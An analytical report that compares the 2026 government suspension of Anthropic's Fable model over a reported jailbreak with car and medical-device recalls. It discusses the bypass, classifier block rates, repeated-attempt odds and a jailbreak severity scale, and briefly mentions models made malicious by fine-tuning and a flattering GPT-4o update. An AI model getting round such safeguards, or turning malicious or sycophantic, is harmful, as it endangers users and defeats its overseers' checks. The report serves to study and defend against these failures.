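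In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that officials also worried about unauthorized Chinese access. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised this concern with the company, according to Fortune.

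Some outsiders thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) quotes Girnus and several critics of the order.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work. The company gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that many, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

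Several independent experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report.

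The public evidence favors Anthropic on how dangerous this particular bypass was. Removing one model does little good if several others will do the same thing. But the tests don't fully answer the government's concern, because a bypass that reveals little today may be a sign that a worse one is possible. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. A short pause to find out the extent of the vulnerability would have been defensible, especially since the model was three days old and an older one could replace it.

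The government's position is harder to reconcile with its own testers' reported conclusion. Kessler told the committee that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers may have reached that view only after the order.

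It is still unclear whether Anthropic turned down a reasonable request. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complains that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, while Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. Both could be true, since Anthropic had said publicly at launch that no safeguard was perfect, and the government could have approved the release knowing that someone would find a bypass. The two sides apparently hadn't agreed on how to respond when that happened.

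### The new classifier

Anthropic fixed the problem without retraining Fable. Working with the government, it trained a better filter, called a classifier, that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When this happens, Fable's users get a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and it had already made Fable's margin larger than any earlier model's. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique got past the block on some requests within this margin, but not on the harmful requests beyond it. The new classifier blocks the technique but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how many more, so customers couldn't estimate the effect on their own work before trying it.

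The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and a new technique could get through much more often. Even with 99% of attempts blocked, someone making 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Repeated attempts also give its monitoring more chances to detect the attack.

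Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. On June 12, the stored data would have covered every request since the launch, so the company could have looked for anyone else who had used the technique. A host that stores no customer data can fix a fault but can't find out who exploited it before the fix.

While training the classifier, Anthropic could in principle have sent all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and kept Fable running for everything else. That would have dealt with the alleged fault within hours, but it wouldn't have satisfied the order, which restricted who could use the model regardless of what they asked it.

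### Severity scores as recall thresholds

A rule that withdrew every model with a known jailbreak would leave few models on the market. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Providers and governments therefore need a way to decide which jailbreaks are serious.

When it restored Fable, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria. It is developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

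| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same thing | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes specialist knowledge to find | It is already public |

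In the more detailed version that Anthropic published afterward, the assessor adds up the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically level 0. Assessors can raise the level, for example if there is no quick fix, but can't lower it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would be at level 0, because other models could do the same work. By Sacks's account, it would score high on capability gain. The scale wouldn't have settled the argument, but both sides would have known from it to start by trying the same task on a few public models. That test is quick, and the result could have been available before anyone drafted an export order.

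The scale is incomplete as a recall threshold because no level triggers a withdrawal. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A customer would also want to know at what level the provider would suspend the model, and how long it would try other fixes first. Who does the scoring also matters, because a provider has an interest in a low score. In this case, the government and Anthropic's own investor disagreed with Anthropic.

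The baseline for capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when nothing else could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behavior is at level 0. A changing baseline makes sense for judging how much a jailbreak helps attackers. But if it were used to decide recalls, a provider could restore a suspended model without fixing anything once its competitors had caught up, and a weakness shared by every model would never lead to a recall.

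The scale covers only cyberattacks, so it wouldn't apply to an insurer's model that underpays claims from certain neighborhoods. A host could adapt two of the criteria by asking how much worse the model's decisions are than those of the adjusters it replaced, and how many kinds of claim the fault affects. But it would have to reverse the discoverability criterion, because a jailbreak is less dangerous when few attackers will find it, while an accidental fault harms people for longer when it is hard to notice.

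Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. In November 2026, Anthropic still called the proposal an "early draft" on its page, and no other company or government appears to have formally adopted it.

### Export controls as a recall instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. Kessler told Congress that other departments don't have to sign off on such a letter. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

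It isn't clear that using a hosted model counts as an export, because the user receives only an answer, not the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Giving a foreigner in the US access to technology counts as an export only if it reveals the technology itself. The department could argue that foreign companies can copy a model through distillation, but the essay finds this unconvincing because the same rules exempt a program's machine-readable form, even though engineers can, with effort, recover the original code from it. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House passed a bill to cover remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law clearly covered it already.

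Even if the order was lawful, it lacked much of what a company needs to carry out a recall. Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the fault, according to Anthropic, so the company had to negotiate what would count as a fix. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the terms later. A statute written for recalls could require the government to state the defect and provide a way to appeal.

The main advantage of export controls is speed, and the government may well use them this way again. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's officially voluntary process for new models. On the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved.

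### Effects on customers and derivatives

The best-documented complaint came from Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers. It sued the government on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Some of Legion's developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the company would have been affected even if Anthropic had been able to screen users. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable. Such a claim depends on what the contract allows when a government intervenes.

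These are a plaintiff's claims. Fable had been on sale for only three days, and Legion could still use Opus 4.8, which had presumably met its needs the week before. Legion's stronger argument is that competitors might gain an advantage while it waited, but other US companies had lost Fable too. A suspension six months later, after customers had rebuilt their products around the model, would probably have done much more damage.

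Greenberg Traurig singled out customers whose software automatically adopts the newest model. These customers could have switched to Fable that week without deciding to, then lost it on Friday. The firm advised companies to check which model each of their systems calls, and to record when access stopped and what replaced it. Anthropic also warned investors in its IPO prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

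There is no public record of a customized version of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so any lesson for derivatives is an inference. A similar order against a base model that customers had fine-tuned would probably take the derivatives offline too. Anthropic's other customers could switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening, but the insurer would get a general model not trained on its claims. To avoid that, it would need a second derivative already trained on a different base.

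Restoring access to derivatives might be easier. Each one normally belongs to a single known customer, so a host could bring them back one customer at a time, as the government did with Mythos. The insurer could speed this up by keeping a list of the employees who use its model.

If the remedy were a new classifier, the insurer wouldn't have to retrain, but it should rerun its test claims before going back into service, particularly if it sells insurance against hacking. Hacking claims describe malware and stolen passwords, so a stricter cybersecurity filter might send some of them to the general model.

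## Car recalls and Tesla's software remedies

Unlike the order against Fable 5, US car recalls follow written rules that require the manufacturer to describe the fault and the repair. Manufacturers now carry out many recalls by sending new software to the cars, much as a host can repair a model on its own servers. The regulator sometimes later checks whether the new software worked, with mixed results.

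### From a suspected defect to a free repair

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, oversees car recalls. A defect requires a recall only if it creates an unreasonable risk to safety, as failing brakes do but a broken radio normally doesn't. The defect can be in the design, so a car built exactly as its maker intended may still need a recall.

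Either the manufacturer or the head of NHTSA can decide that a safety defect exists. The manufacturer then has five working days to report it, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 573—Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*. The first report can have gaps, but it has to identify the vehicles and describe the defect. Because the deadline runs from the decision, a manufacturer that takes months to decide also delays its report.

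Next, the manufacturer writes to the owners, normally within 60 days of its report. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it must send the envelope format to NHTSA at least five business days before mailing, unless the agency has already approved it. The manufacturer must provide the remedy, usually a repair, for free. It also reports each quarter on how many vehicles it has fixed, and if too few owners respond, NHTSA can call for a second notice.

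A software update counts as a repair, and car makers call it a recall even if the vehicle stays in use. The rules for medical devices, by contrast, distinguish a correction from a removal.

Recalls that require a trip to a dealer usually leave many cars unrepaired. The recall letter may go to an old address or a previous owner. Some owners don't think the defect is worth the trip, and others go and find that the parts haven't arrived. A remote update avoids most of these problems.

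### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering, called Autosteer, with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. The driver still has to watch the road. NHTSA began investigating in August 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes, according to The Washington Times (2024). The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in ways that Tesla could have foreseen.

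NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) recounts that Tesla filed the recall on December 12, 2023, after discussions with the agency. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, every Tesla with any version of Autopilot. Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The insurer would have a similar defect if its claims model worked as designed but its adjusters approved whatever the model suggested.

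Tesla's update therefore dealt mainly with the driver, adding checks on those who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or while approaching traffic controls such as stoplights. According to Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention could lose access to Autosteer.

The update reached nearly every car, as Tesla's figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) show. The percentages are calculated from those figures.

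| End of | Cars fixed | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
| June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% |
| September 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% |
| December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% |
| December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

Tesla reported none of the remaining 23,728 cars (1.2%) as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe for a recall that goes back to 2012 models. Some of them probably no longer exist.

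### The inquiry into the Autopilot update

On April 25, 2024, less than five months after Tesla filed the recall, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy is adequate. Its notice, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists 20 crashes after the update, with no recorded injuries.

Twenty crashes among about two million cars aren't enough to show that the update failed. To judge that, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile driven with Autopilot on, before and after the update. Some of those crashes might have happened even with a perfect remedy.

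NHTSA's own tests are stronger evidence. In a letter to Tesla, quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), the agency said that with the camera obscured, it was "unable to identify a difference" between the old and new software in when the driver warnings began. This was only one test condition, but if the obscured camera was the one that watches the driver, anyone who wanted to avoid the warnings could recreate it by taping over the camera.

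Tesla also told NHTSA that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part, so a car could apparently count as fixed in the quarterly figures while part of the fix was switched off. A host would have the same problem if it repaired the insurer's model with a new system message that the insurer's programmers could delete.

Tesla had sent out further updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA also asked why they weren't part of the recall. More than two and a half years later, the agency doesn't appear to have announced a conclusion.

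The agency accepts remote repairs in other cases. In June 2026 it closed an investigation into the loss of power steering assistance in about 376,000 Tesla cars, which Tesla had recalled and fixed remotely, according to Quartz (2026). That update addressed voltage irregularities and stress on circuit boards. Engineers can measure voltage before and after an update, whereas the Autopilot update would work only if drivers paid more attention.

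### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is more like a model host. It owns all its cars, so it can update them without asking anyone, and they have no drivers whose habits need to change.

In 2025 Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. Waymo explained the cause in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car could drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The problem with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update arose similarly, from combining changes that each looked reasonable on their own.

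The repair was quick:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet has the faulty release |
| September 22 | First known incident |
| October | Engineers identify the cause and write a fix |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to send the fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | All 3,067 affected cars receive it |
| December 2 | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |

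Waymo repaired the last car 56 days after the first known incident and 18 days after it decided to send the fix. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The recall came 15 days after the repair was complete, so in practice it put the fault and the fix on public record. Waymo didn't have to send letters to owners because it owned all the cars.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off. An NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

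More incidents followed, including two in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, about two months after the last car received the update. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, is examining both. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

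Waymo may have fixed the original fault and still had another with the same result. NHTSA is trying to find the causes of the later incidents. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging, although a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices it and issues one. With hindsight, Waymo should probably have accepted the district's request to pause for a few hours on school days, which would have protected the children while Waymo found out whether the fix worked.

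### Restricting the cars before repairing them

Waymo took a more cautious approach when its cars drove into freeway construction zones. On May 18, 2026, seven of them drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, before it knew the cause. It updated 3,871 cars between June 16 and June 29 and began returning to freeways on June 25.

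The problem came back, and Waymo recorded 11 more incidents in closed lanes from October 1 to November 9, with no collisions or injuries. It took its cars off freeways again and recalled all 4,488 of them, this time without a permanent fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that California had already banned the cars from its freeways.

Both times, the restriction was the more reliable measure. Keeping a car off the freeway prevents it from entering closed freeway lanes, even if nobody understands why it enters them. Waymo also applied an interim remedy to all 3,791 cars affected by a flaw in how they handled flooded roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

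A host could restrict a customized model in the same way if it can separate the risky requests from the rest. If the insurer's model handles door damage claims well but undervalues injuries, the host or the insurer could send injury claims to adjusters and let the model continue with the door claims. Waymo lifted its freeway restriction within days of starting to send out the update, and the lesson is to keep a restriction until the repaired model has passed a demanding test.

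### Vehicles built in stages

Each recall described so far involved one manufacturer. A customized model has two makers, the provider that trained the base model and the customer that supplied the examples. Many ambulances, motorhomes and delivery trucks also have two makers. One company builds a chassis with an engine and brakes, and another adds the body.

The chassis maker has to supply a document explaining how the body builder can complete the vehicle and still meet the safety standards. The document may set a maximum weight, for example, or list parts that the body builder must not change. For some standards, the chassis maker can state that it doesn't promise compliance, because that depends entirely on the body.

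The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and noncompliance responsibility* makes a vehicle's manufacturer responsible for safety defects in the vehicle and its original equipment. When a vehicle has two manufacturers, as an ambulance may, a defect report to NHTSA from either one counts for both. In practice, the company whose work caused the defect usually repairs it.

| Fault in the ambulance | Who would normally repair it | Similar fault in the claims model | Who would have to act |
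|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail | Chassis maker | The base model believes confident claimants too readily | Provider |
| The rear doors open while the vehicle is moving | Body builder | The training file contains the adjusters' bias | Insurer corrects the file, provider retrains the model |
| The body is heavier than the document allows | Body builder | The insurer uses the model for a purpose the provider prohibits | Insurer stops, or provider blocks the use |
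| The document gives the wrong weight limit | Chassis maker | The provider's fine-tuning instructions cause the fault | Provider |

The comparison works well for deciding who should pay, but less well for deciding who should do the repair. A body builder has the tools to fix its own doors, while the insurer has never held its model's weights. Even when the fault is entirely the insurer's, it can change only its data, its system message and how it uses the model's answers, so the provider has to make any other changes.

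Faults are also easier to trace in an ambulance than in a customized model. Adding an ambulance body to a chassis leaves the brakes much as they were, but in the insecure-code experiments the same training file made GPT-4o behave maliciously and left GPT-4o mini looking mostly sound. The file and the base model each contributed to the result, so a rule that assigns every fault to one maker would often be arbitrary. The chassis document also has no good equivalent for models, because an engineer can calculate how much weight an axle will bear, but nobody can yet specify which training files a base model can safely absorb.

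Letting one report count for both companies would be a mistake with customized models, because each company knows things the other doesn't. The insurer hears from policyholders who think their payments were too low. The provider knows which other customers use the same base model, but may never see the policyholders' complaints.

The rule for shared parts would suit a base model better. When several car makers install the same faulty airbag, the airbag company reports the defect in the part, and each car maker reports on its own vehicles. If a base model had a fault, its provider would report it and list the derivatives, and each customer would report what its own derivative had been used to decide. The insurer would report on claims payments, for example, and a hospital would report on patients.

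### What remote updates change

A remote update can fix cars even when their owners don't respond to a recall. Tesla fixed nine out of ten cars in less than four months, and Waymo reached its whole fleet in 12 days. A host of customized AI models could do better, because correcting one shared base model would change every adapter that runs on it at once.

Software updates can spread faults as efficiently as fixes. Waymo's school bus problem began with a routine software release that reached most of its fleet within about a month. Waymo sent the fix out in stages, which lets a company stop if the first cars to receive it have problems. A host could likewise send a small share of requests to the repaired model first, if the fault is mild enough for customers to wait.

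Completion rates also become less informative. When owners had to visit a dealer, a low rate meant that dangerous cars were still on the road. A host's report that it has updated 100% of its derivatives shows only that its own servers work. NHTSA opened queries into both the Autopilot and the school bus updates even though the software had reached nearly all the cars.

A host therefore needs a second figure, the rate of the fault before and after the repair. Measuring the rate of a rare fault takes many cases. Suppose the insurer's model made a certain serious mistake in one claim out of 1,000 before the repair. If the repair did nothing, the chance of seeing no mistake in *n* new claims would be 0.999 to the power of *n*, or about 90% for 100 claims. The insurer would need about 3,000 claims without a mistake to bring that chance down to 5%.

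A host has an advantage over a car maker in testing a repair, because it can run thousands of old claims through the repaired model in an afternoon if the insurer has kept them. Waymo can simulate past encounters with school buses, but a simulation may leave out whatever confused the car. Old claims, however, cover only situations that have already come up. Passing validation before release, as Waymo's school bus fix did, doesn't guarantee that a repair works, so the insurer should keep checking a sample of new claims for several months afterward.

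Remote updates also make it easy to fix a fault without telling anyone. Tesla sent related updates outside its recall, and Waymo had finished its repair before it decided to call the repair a recall. A quiet fix may be enough for a car that has never had an accident, but the insurer needs to know about the fault because it still owes money to policyholders it underpaid while using the faulty model. NHTSA's recall form has a section for reimbursing owners, which Waymo left blank because it owned all the cars. A host's notice should give the dates when the faulty version was running, so that the insurer can find the claims it decided in that period and pay the difference.

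## Medical device recalls when removal can harm the patient

Unlike the owner of a recalled car, a patient with a recalled pacemaker can't stop using it until the repair is ready. Removing it requires surgery, and even updating its software carries a small risk. Doctors and manufacturers therefore have to compare the harm a repair could do with the harm of leaving the fault alone. A host faces a similar decision about a customized model that a hospital or an insurer relies on all day.

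### How FDA classifies and checks recalls

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, but manufacturers conduct almost all recalls voluntarily, according to its *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*. In a removal, the manufacturer takes the device from where it is used. In a correction, it repairs, adjusts, relabels or inspects the device without moving it. Monitoring the patient also counts as a correction. Shutting down the insurer's claims model would resemble a removal, while adding a filter or retraining it would resemble a correction.

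FDA doesn't count stock recovery, which applies to products still under the manufacturer's control, as a recall. Stock recovery excludes anything the manufacturer has already released for use, so the insurer's model wouldn't qualify. A provider might still argue that a hosted model needs no recall because its weights never leave the provider's servers.

FDA puts each recall in one of three classes. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

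| Class | Likely harm | Similar fault in a hospital's customized model |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | It recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm | It schedules some routine checkups a week late |
| III | Harm is unlikely | It misspells the name of a ward |

FDA chooses the recall class through a health hazard evaluation. It considers whether anyone has been hurt, whether existing conditions could make the danger worse, and which groups are most at risk. It then judges how serious the harm would be, how likely it is, and what the immediate and long-term consequences are. These criteria all concern health, so a host would need a different scale for a model that underpays claims.

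The evaluation covers the danger of the fault. The manufacturer addresses the danger of removing the product in the next step, when it plans the recall and has to consider whether essential products will remain available. The plan also sets the recall's depth, or how far down the distribution chain the notice must go. For the claims model, a shallow recall would stop at the insurer, while a deep one would reach the policyholders the model caused to be underpaid.

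The next step is effectiveness checks, which verify that everyone who should have received the notice did receive it and acted on it. The manufacturer contacts all of these recipients at level A, between 10% and 100% at level B, 10% at level C, 2% at level D, and none at level E. A host with 1,000 affected customers would contact 100 at level C and 20 at level D. The manufacturer usually sends FDA a progress report every two to four weeks until the agency closes the recall. Like completion rates for car recalls, these checks and reports don't measure whether the repair works.

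Manufacturers have less freedom over reporting than over the recall itself. If a company corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk, it must tell FDA within ten working days of starting the correction or removal, even if users caused the problem. If a company won't act on a device that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, FDA can order the company to stop distributing it and to tell users to stop using it. The company can ask for a hearing, and FDA can later change the order to require a recall.

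### The Abbott pacemaker recall

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters claimed that hackers could attack heart devices made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott bought the next year. The devices communicated by radio with a monitor in the patient's home. In January 2017 the FDA confirmed that someone with an altered monitor could drain a device's battery or make it deliver the wrong pacing or shocks. St. Jude sent a software patch to the monitors that month, but the pacemakers needed new firmware, the software built into the device. The FDA approved the firmware on August 23 as a recall, "specifically a corrective action", according to a notice reprinted in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*.

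*Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), published by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes three flaws in these pacemakers. A nearby attacker could bypass the pacemaker's check on who was sending it commands and then change its settings. The attacker could also drain the battery by repeatedly waking the pacemaker's radio. Two of the models sent patient information without encryption. An attack would take a high level of skill. Researchers had demonstrated one publicly, but the code for it had not been released.

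About 465,000 of the pacemakers were in use in the US, with no known reports of harm from the flaws, according to the American Hospital Association (2017). Naked Security's *Pacemaker gets firmware update* pointed out that an attack might leave no trace, so the lack of reports does not rule out harm.

FDA and Abbott advised against removing and replacing the pacemakers just as a precaution. *FDA recall Z-0035-2018*, AI Analytics' copy of FDA's data on one of the affected product lines, lists the recall as Class II. To install the firmware, a doctor or technician held a wand over the patient's chest for about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in backup mode at a fixed 67 beats per minute.

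Abbott announced the firmware to doctors in its *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017), a letter dated August 28. Naked Security quotes the letter's risk estimates, which Abbott based on earlier firmware updates. The last column shows these estimates applied to all 465,000 US devices.

| Malfunction | Estimated rate | Expected cases in the US |
|---|---|---|
| The update fails and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | About 750 |
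| The pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

CSANZ's *Software upgrade info* (2017), an advisory for Australia and New Zealand, printed the first two rates as 0.61% and 0.23%, apparently because someone dropped a digit from each. A doctor who relied on it would have thought the device was ten times as likely to lose its settings as Abbott estimated.

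### How doctors and patients decided

Abbott's medical advisers recommended that doctors and patients discuss the update at the next scheduled visit, considering the pacemaker's age, the patient's preferences, and how much the patient's heart depended on pacing. They advised that patients who couldn't do without pacing get the update somewhere that could provide temporary pacing and replace the pacemaker if it failed.

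Many doctors decided against the pacemaker update. *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Fox Business, reported in October 2017 that cardiologists at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell and Hartford Hospital weren't recommending it. The FDA had received at least 12 reports of malfunctions during updates, none of which described serious harm. Steven Zweibel of Hartford Hospital worried about harming a patient who had "a one-in-a-billion chance" of being hacked.

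Zweibel's number was probably a figure of speech, and nobody had measured the chance of an attack. If the number were literally true, refusing the update would clearly have been right, because Abbott's estimate for complete failure was about one in 33,000, or 30,000 times as high. FDA's Suzanne Schwartz called the risk from the flaws "unacceptable" and warned doctors not to assume it was too low to matter. The chance of an attack could also rise suddenly for everyone if somebody published working attack code, while the risk of the update would stay about the same. Hartford Hospital said it would reconsider if evidence of a greater hacking risk emerged, but by then clinics would have had to update many patients quickly.

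The hardest decisions concerned patients who depended on their pacemakers, because both a failed update and an attack that interfered with pacing could do them the most harm. Similarly, the customers who depend most on a hosted model suffer most from an outage, and often from a fault in the model as well.

The FDA could press Abbott to offer a fix, but it couldn't require patients to accept one. A host doesn't need each customer's agreement in the same way, but it should find out which customers a sudden change would hurt. A hospital that uses its model to summarize patient records overnight may need a different repair or repair time from an insurer that can send claims to adjusters instead.

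### What went wrong after the update

By November 2019, doctors worldwide had updated about 406,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart out of dangerous rhythms. That was roughly a quarter of Abbott's active devices, according to its *Clinical Update* (2019). About 130 patients (0.032%) had complications after the update, mostly discomfort while the device was in backup mode. About 0.004% of all patients who had the update needed more surgery.

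A 2020 study by Saxon and colleagues gave similar results, according to *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update* (Qian, Channels and colleagues, 2022). Nine of 220,500 updated pacemakers and eight of 196,800 updated defibrillators got stuck in backup mode and had to be removed. Abbott's estimate for complete failure implied about seven pacemakers, close to the actual nine. Saxon and colleagues also found that patients who depended on their pacemakers were less likely to have received the update. They considered this justifiable because no attacks had yet been reported.

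The completion rate near 25% in this device recall partly reflects thousands of decisions that the update wasn't worth the risk. The same rate would look like a failure in a car recall. Tesla's Autopilot update, by comparison, reached nearly 99% of the recalled cars. FDA closed the recall listed by AI Analytics in July 2020.

Those decisions did not account for a risk that appeared later. Qian and colleagues describe a 56-year-old woman whose defibrillator still had its old firmware, although her home monitor had probably received the 2017 patch. The monitor connected and disconnected several times in quick succession. The old firmware treated this as a possible cyberattack and switched the defibrillator to backup mode, in which it could shock her for a heart rate above 146 beats per minute. Her doctors had set the lowest threshold at 160. She received one shock while sitting on her couch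 and another two hours later. The doctors think the device misclassified a fast but less dangerous rhythm as a deadly one, but backup mode stores no recordings that could confirm this.

About 0.3% of some 83,000 defibrillators followed through the home monitors had switched to backup mode this way, and none of those that switched had the new firmware. That is more than 70 times the rate at which updates had led to replacement, although her doctors could restore her settings without surgery. Leaving the old firmware in place had become riskier because the manufacturer had repaired the monitor it communicated with. For the same reason, a host that changes its shared software but leaves customers' old adapters running should test the two together.

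A fallback can also be dangerous. Boston Scientific's pacemakers have a Safety Mode meant to keep the heart beating when the device has a serious problem. According to *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (2025), the company disclosed in 2023 that this mode might pause pacing for about 20 seconds, and that three patients who depended on their pacemakers had died. An insurer that plans to fall back on an older AI model should run a day's claims through that model before it needs the fallback.

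Boston Scientific later recalled more than a million pacemakers from another family because a battery problem could trigger Safety Mode. FDA linked the problem to more than 800 injuries and two deaths and classified the recall as Class I. The remedy was again a software update, which had two "unintended behaviors", including inaccurate battery measurements near a magnet. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers* reports that the company still strongly recommended the update for every device because it considered the update safer than replacement. Abbott had left the decision to update to each doctor, but in that case there were no known injuries.

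### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Pacemaker firmware follows rules that engineers wrote, but recalls also affect medical devices that include AI. The best-known figures come from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025), which matched 950 FDA-cleared AI-enabled devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been the subject of 182 recall events.

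| Cause given by the manufacturer | Recall events | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis or measurement | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the same process. The 43.4% is a share of recall events, and the study estimates that 96.6% of the devices had no recall in their first year. Lee and colleagues counted every pairing of a device and a recall number as an event, which inflates the total. Boston Scientific's battery problem accounted for 27 separate recalls.

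Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through a process that doesn't require manufacturers to test them on patients. After adjusting for company type, specialty and clearance date, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Public companies may also sell more units, which would give users more chances to find a fault.

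The study relied on published reports of validation, so some of the devices it counted as unvalidated may have passed unpublished tests. Devices cleared after 2022 had little time to fail. The study also left out software updates that manufacturers hadn't labeled as recalls, comparable to those Tesla sent outside its Autopilot recall.

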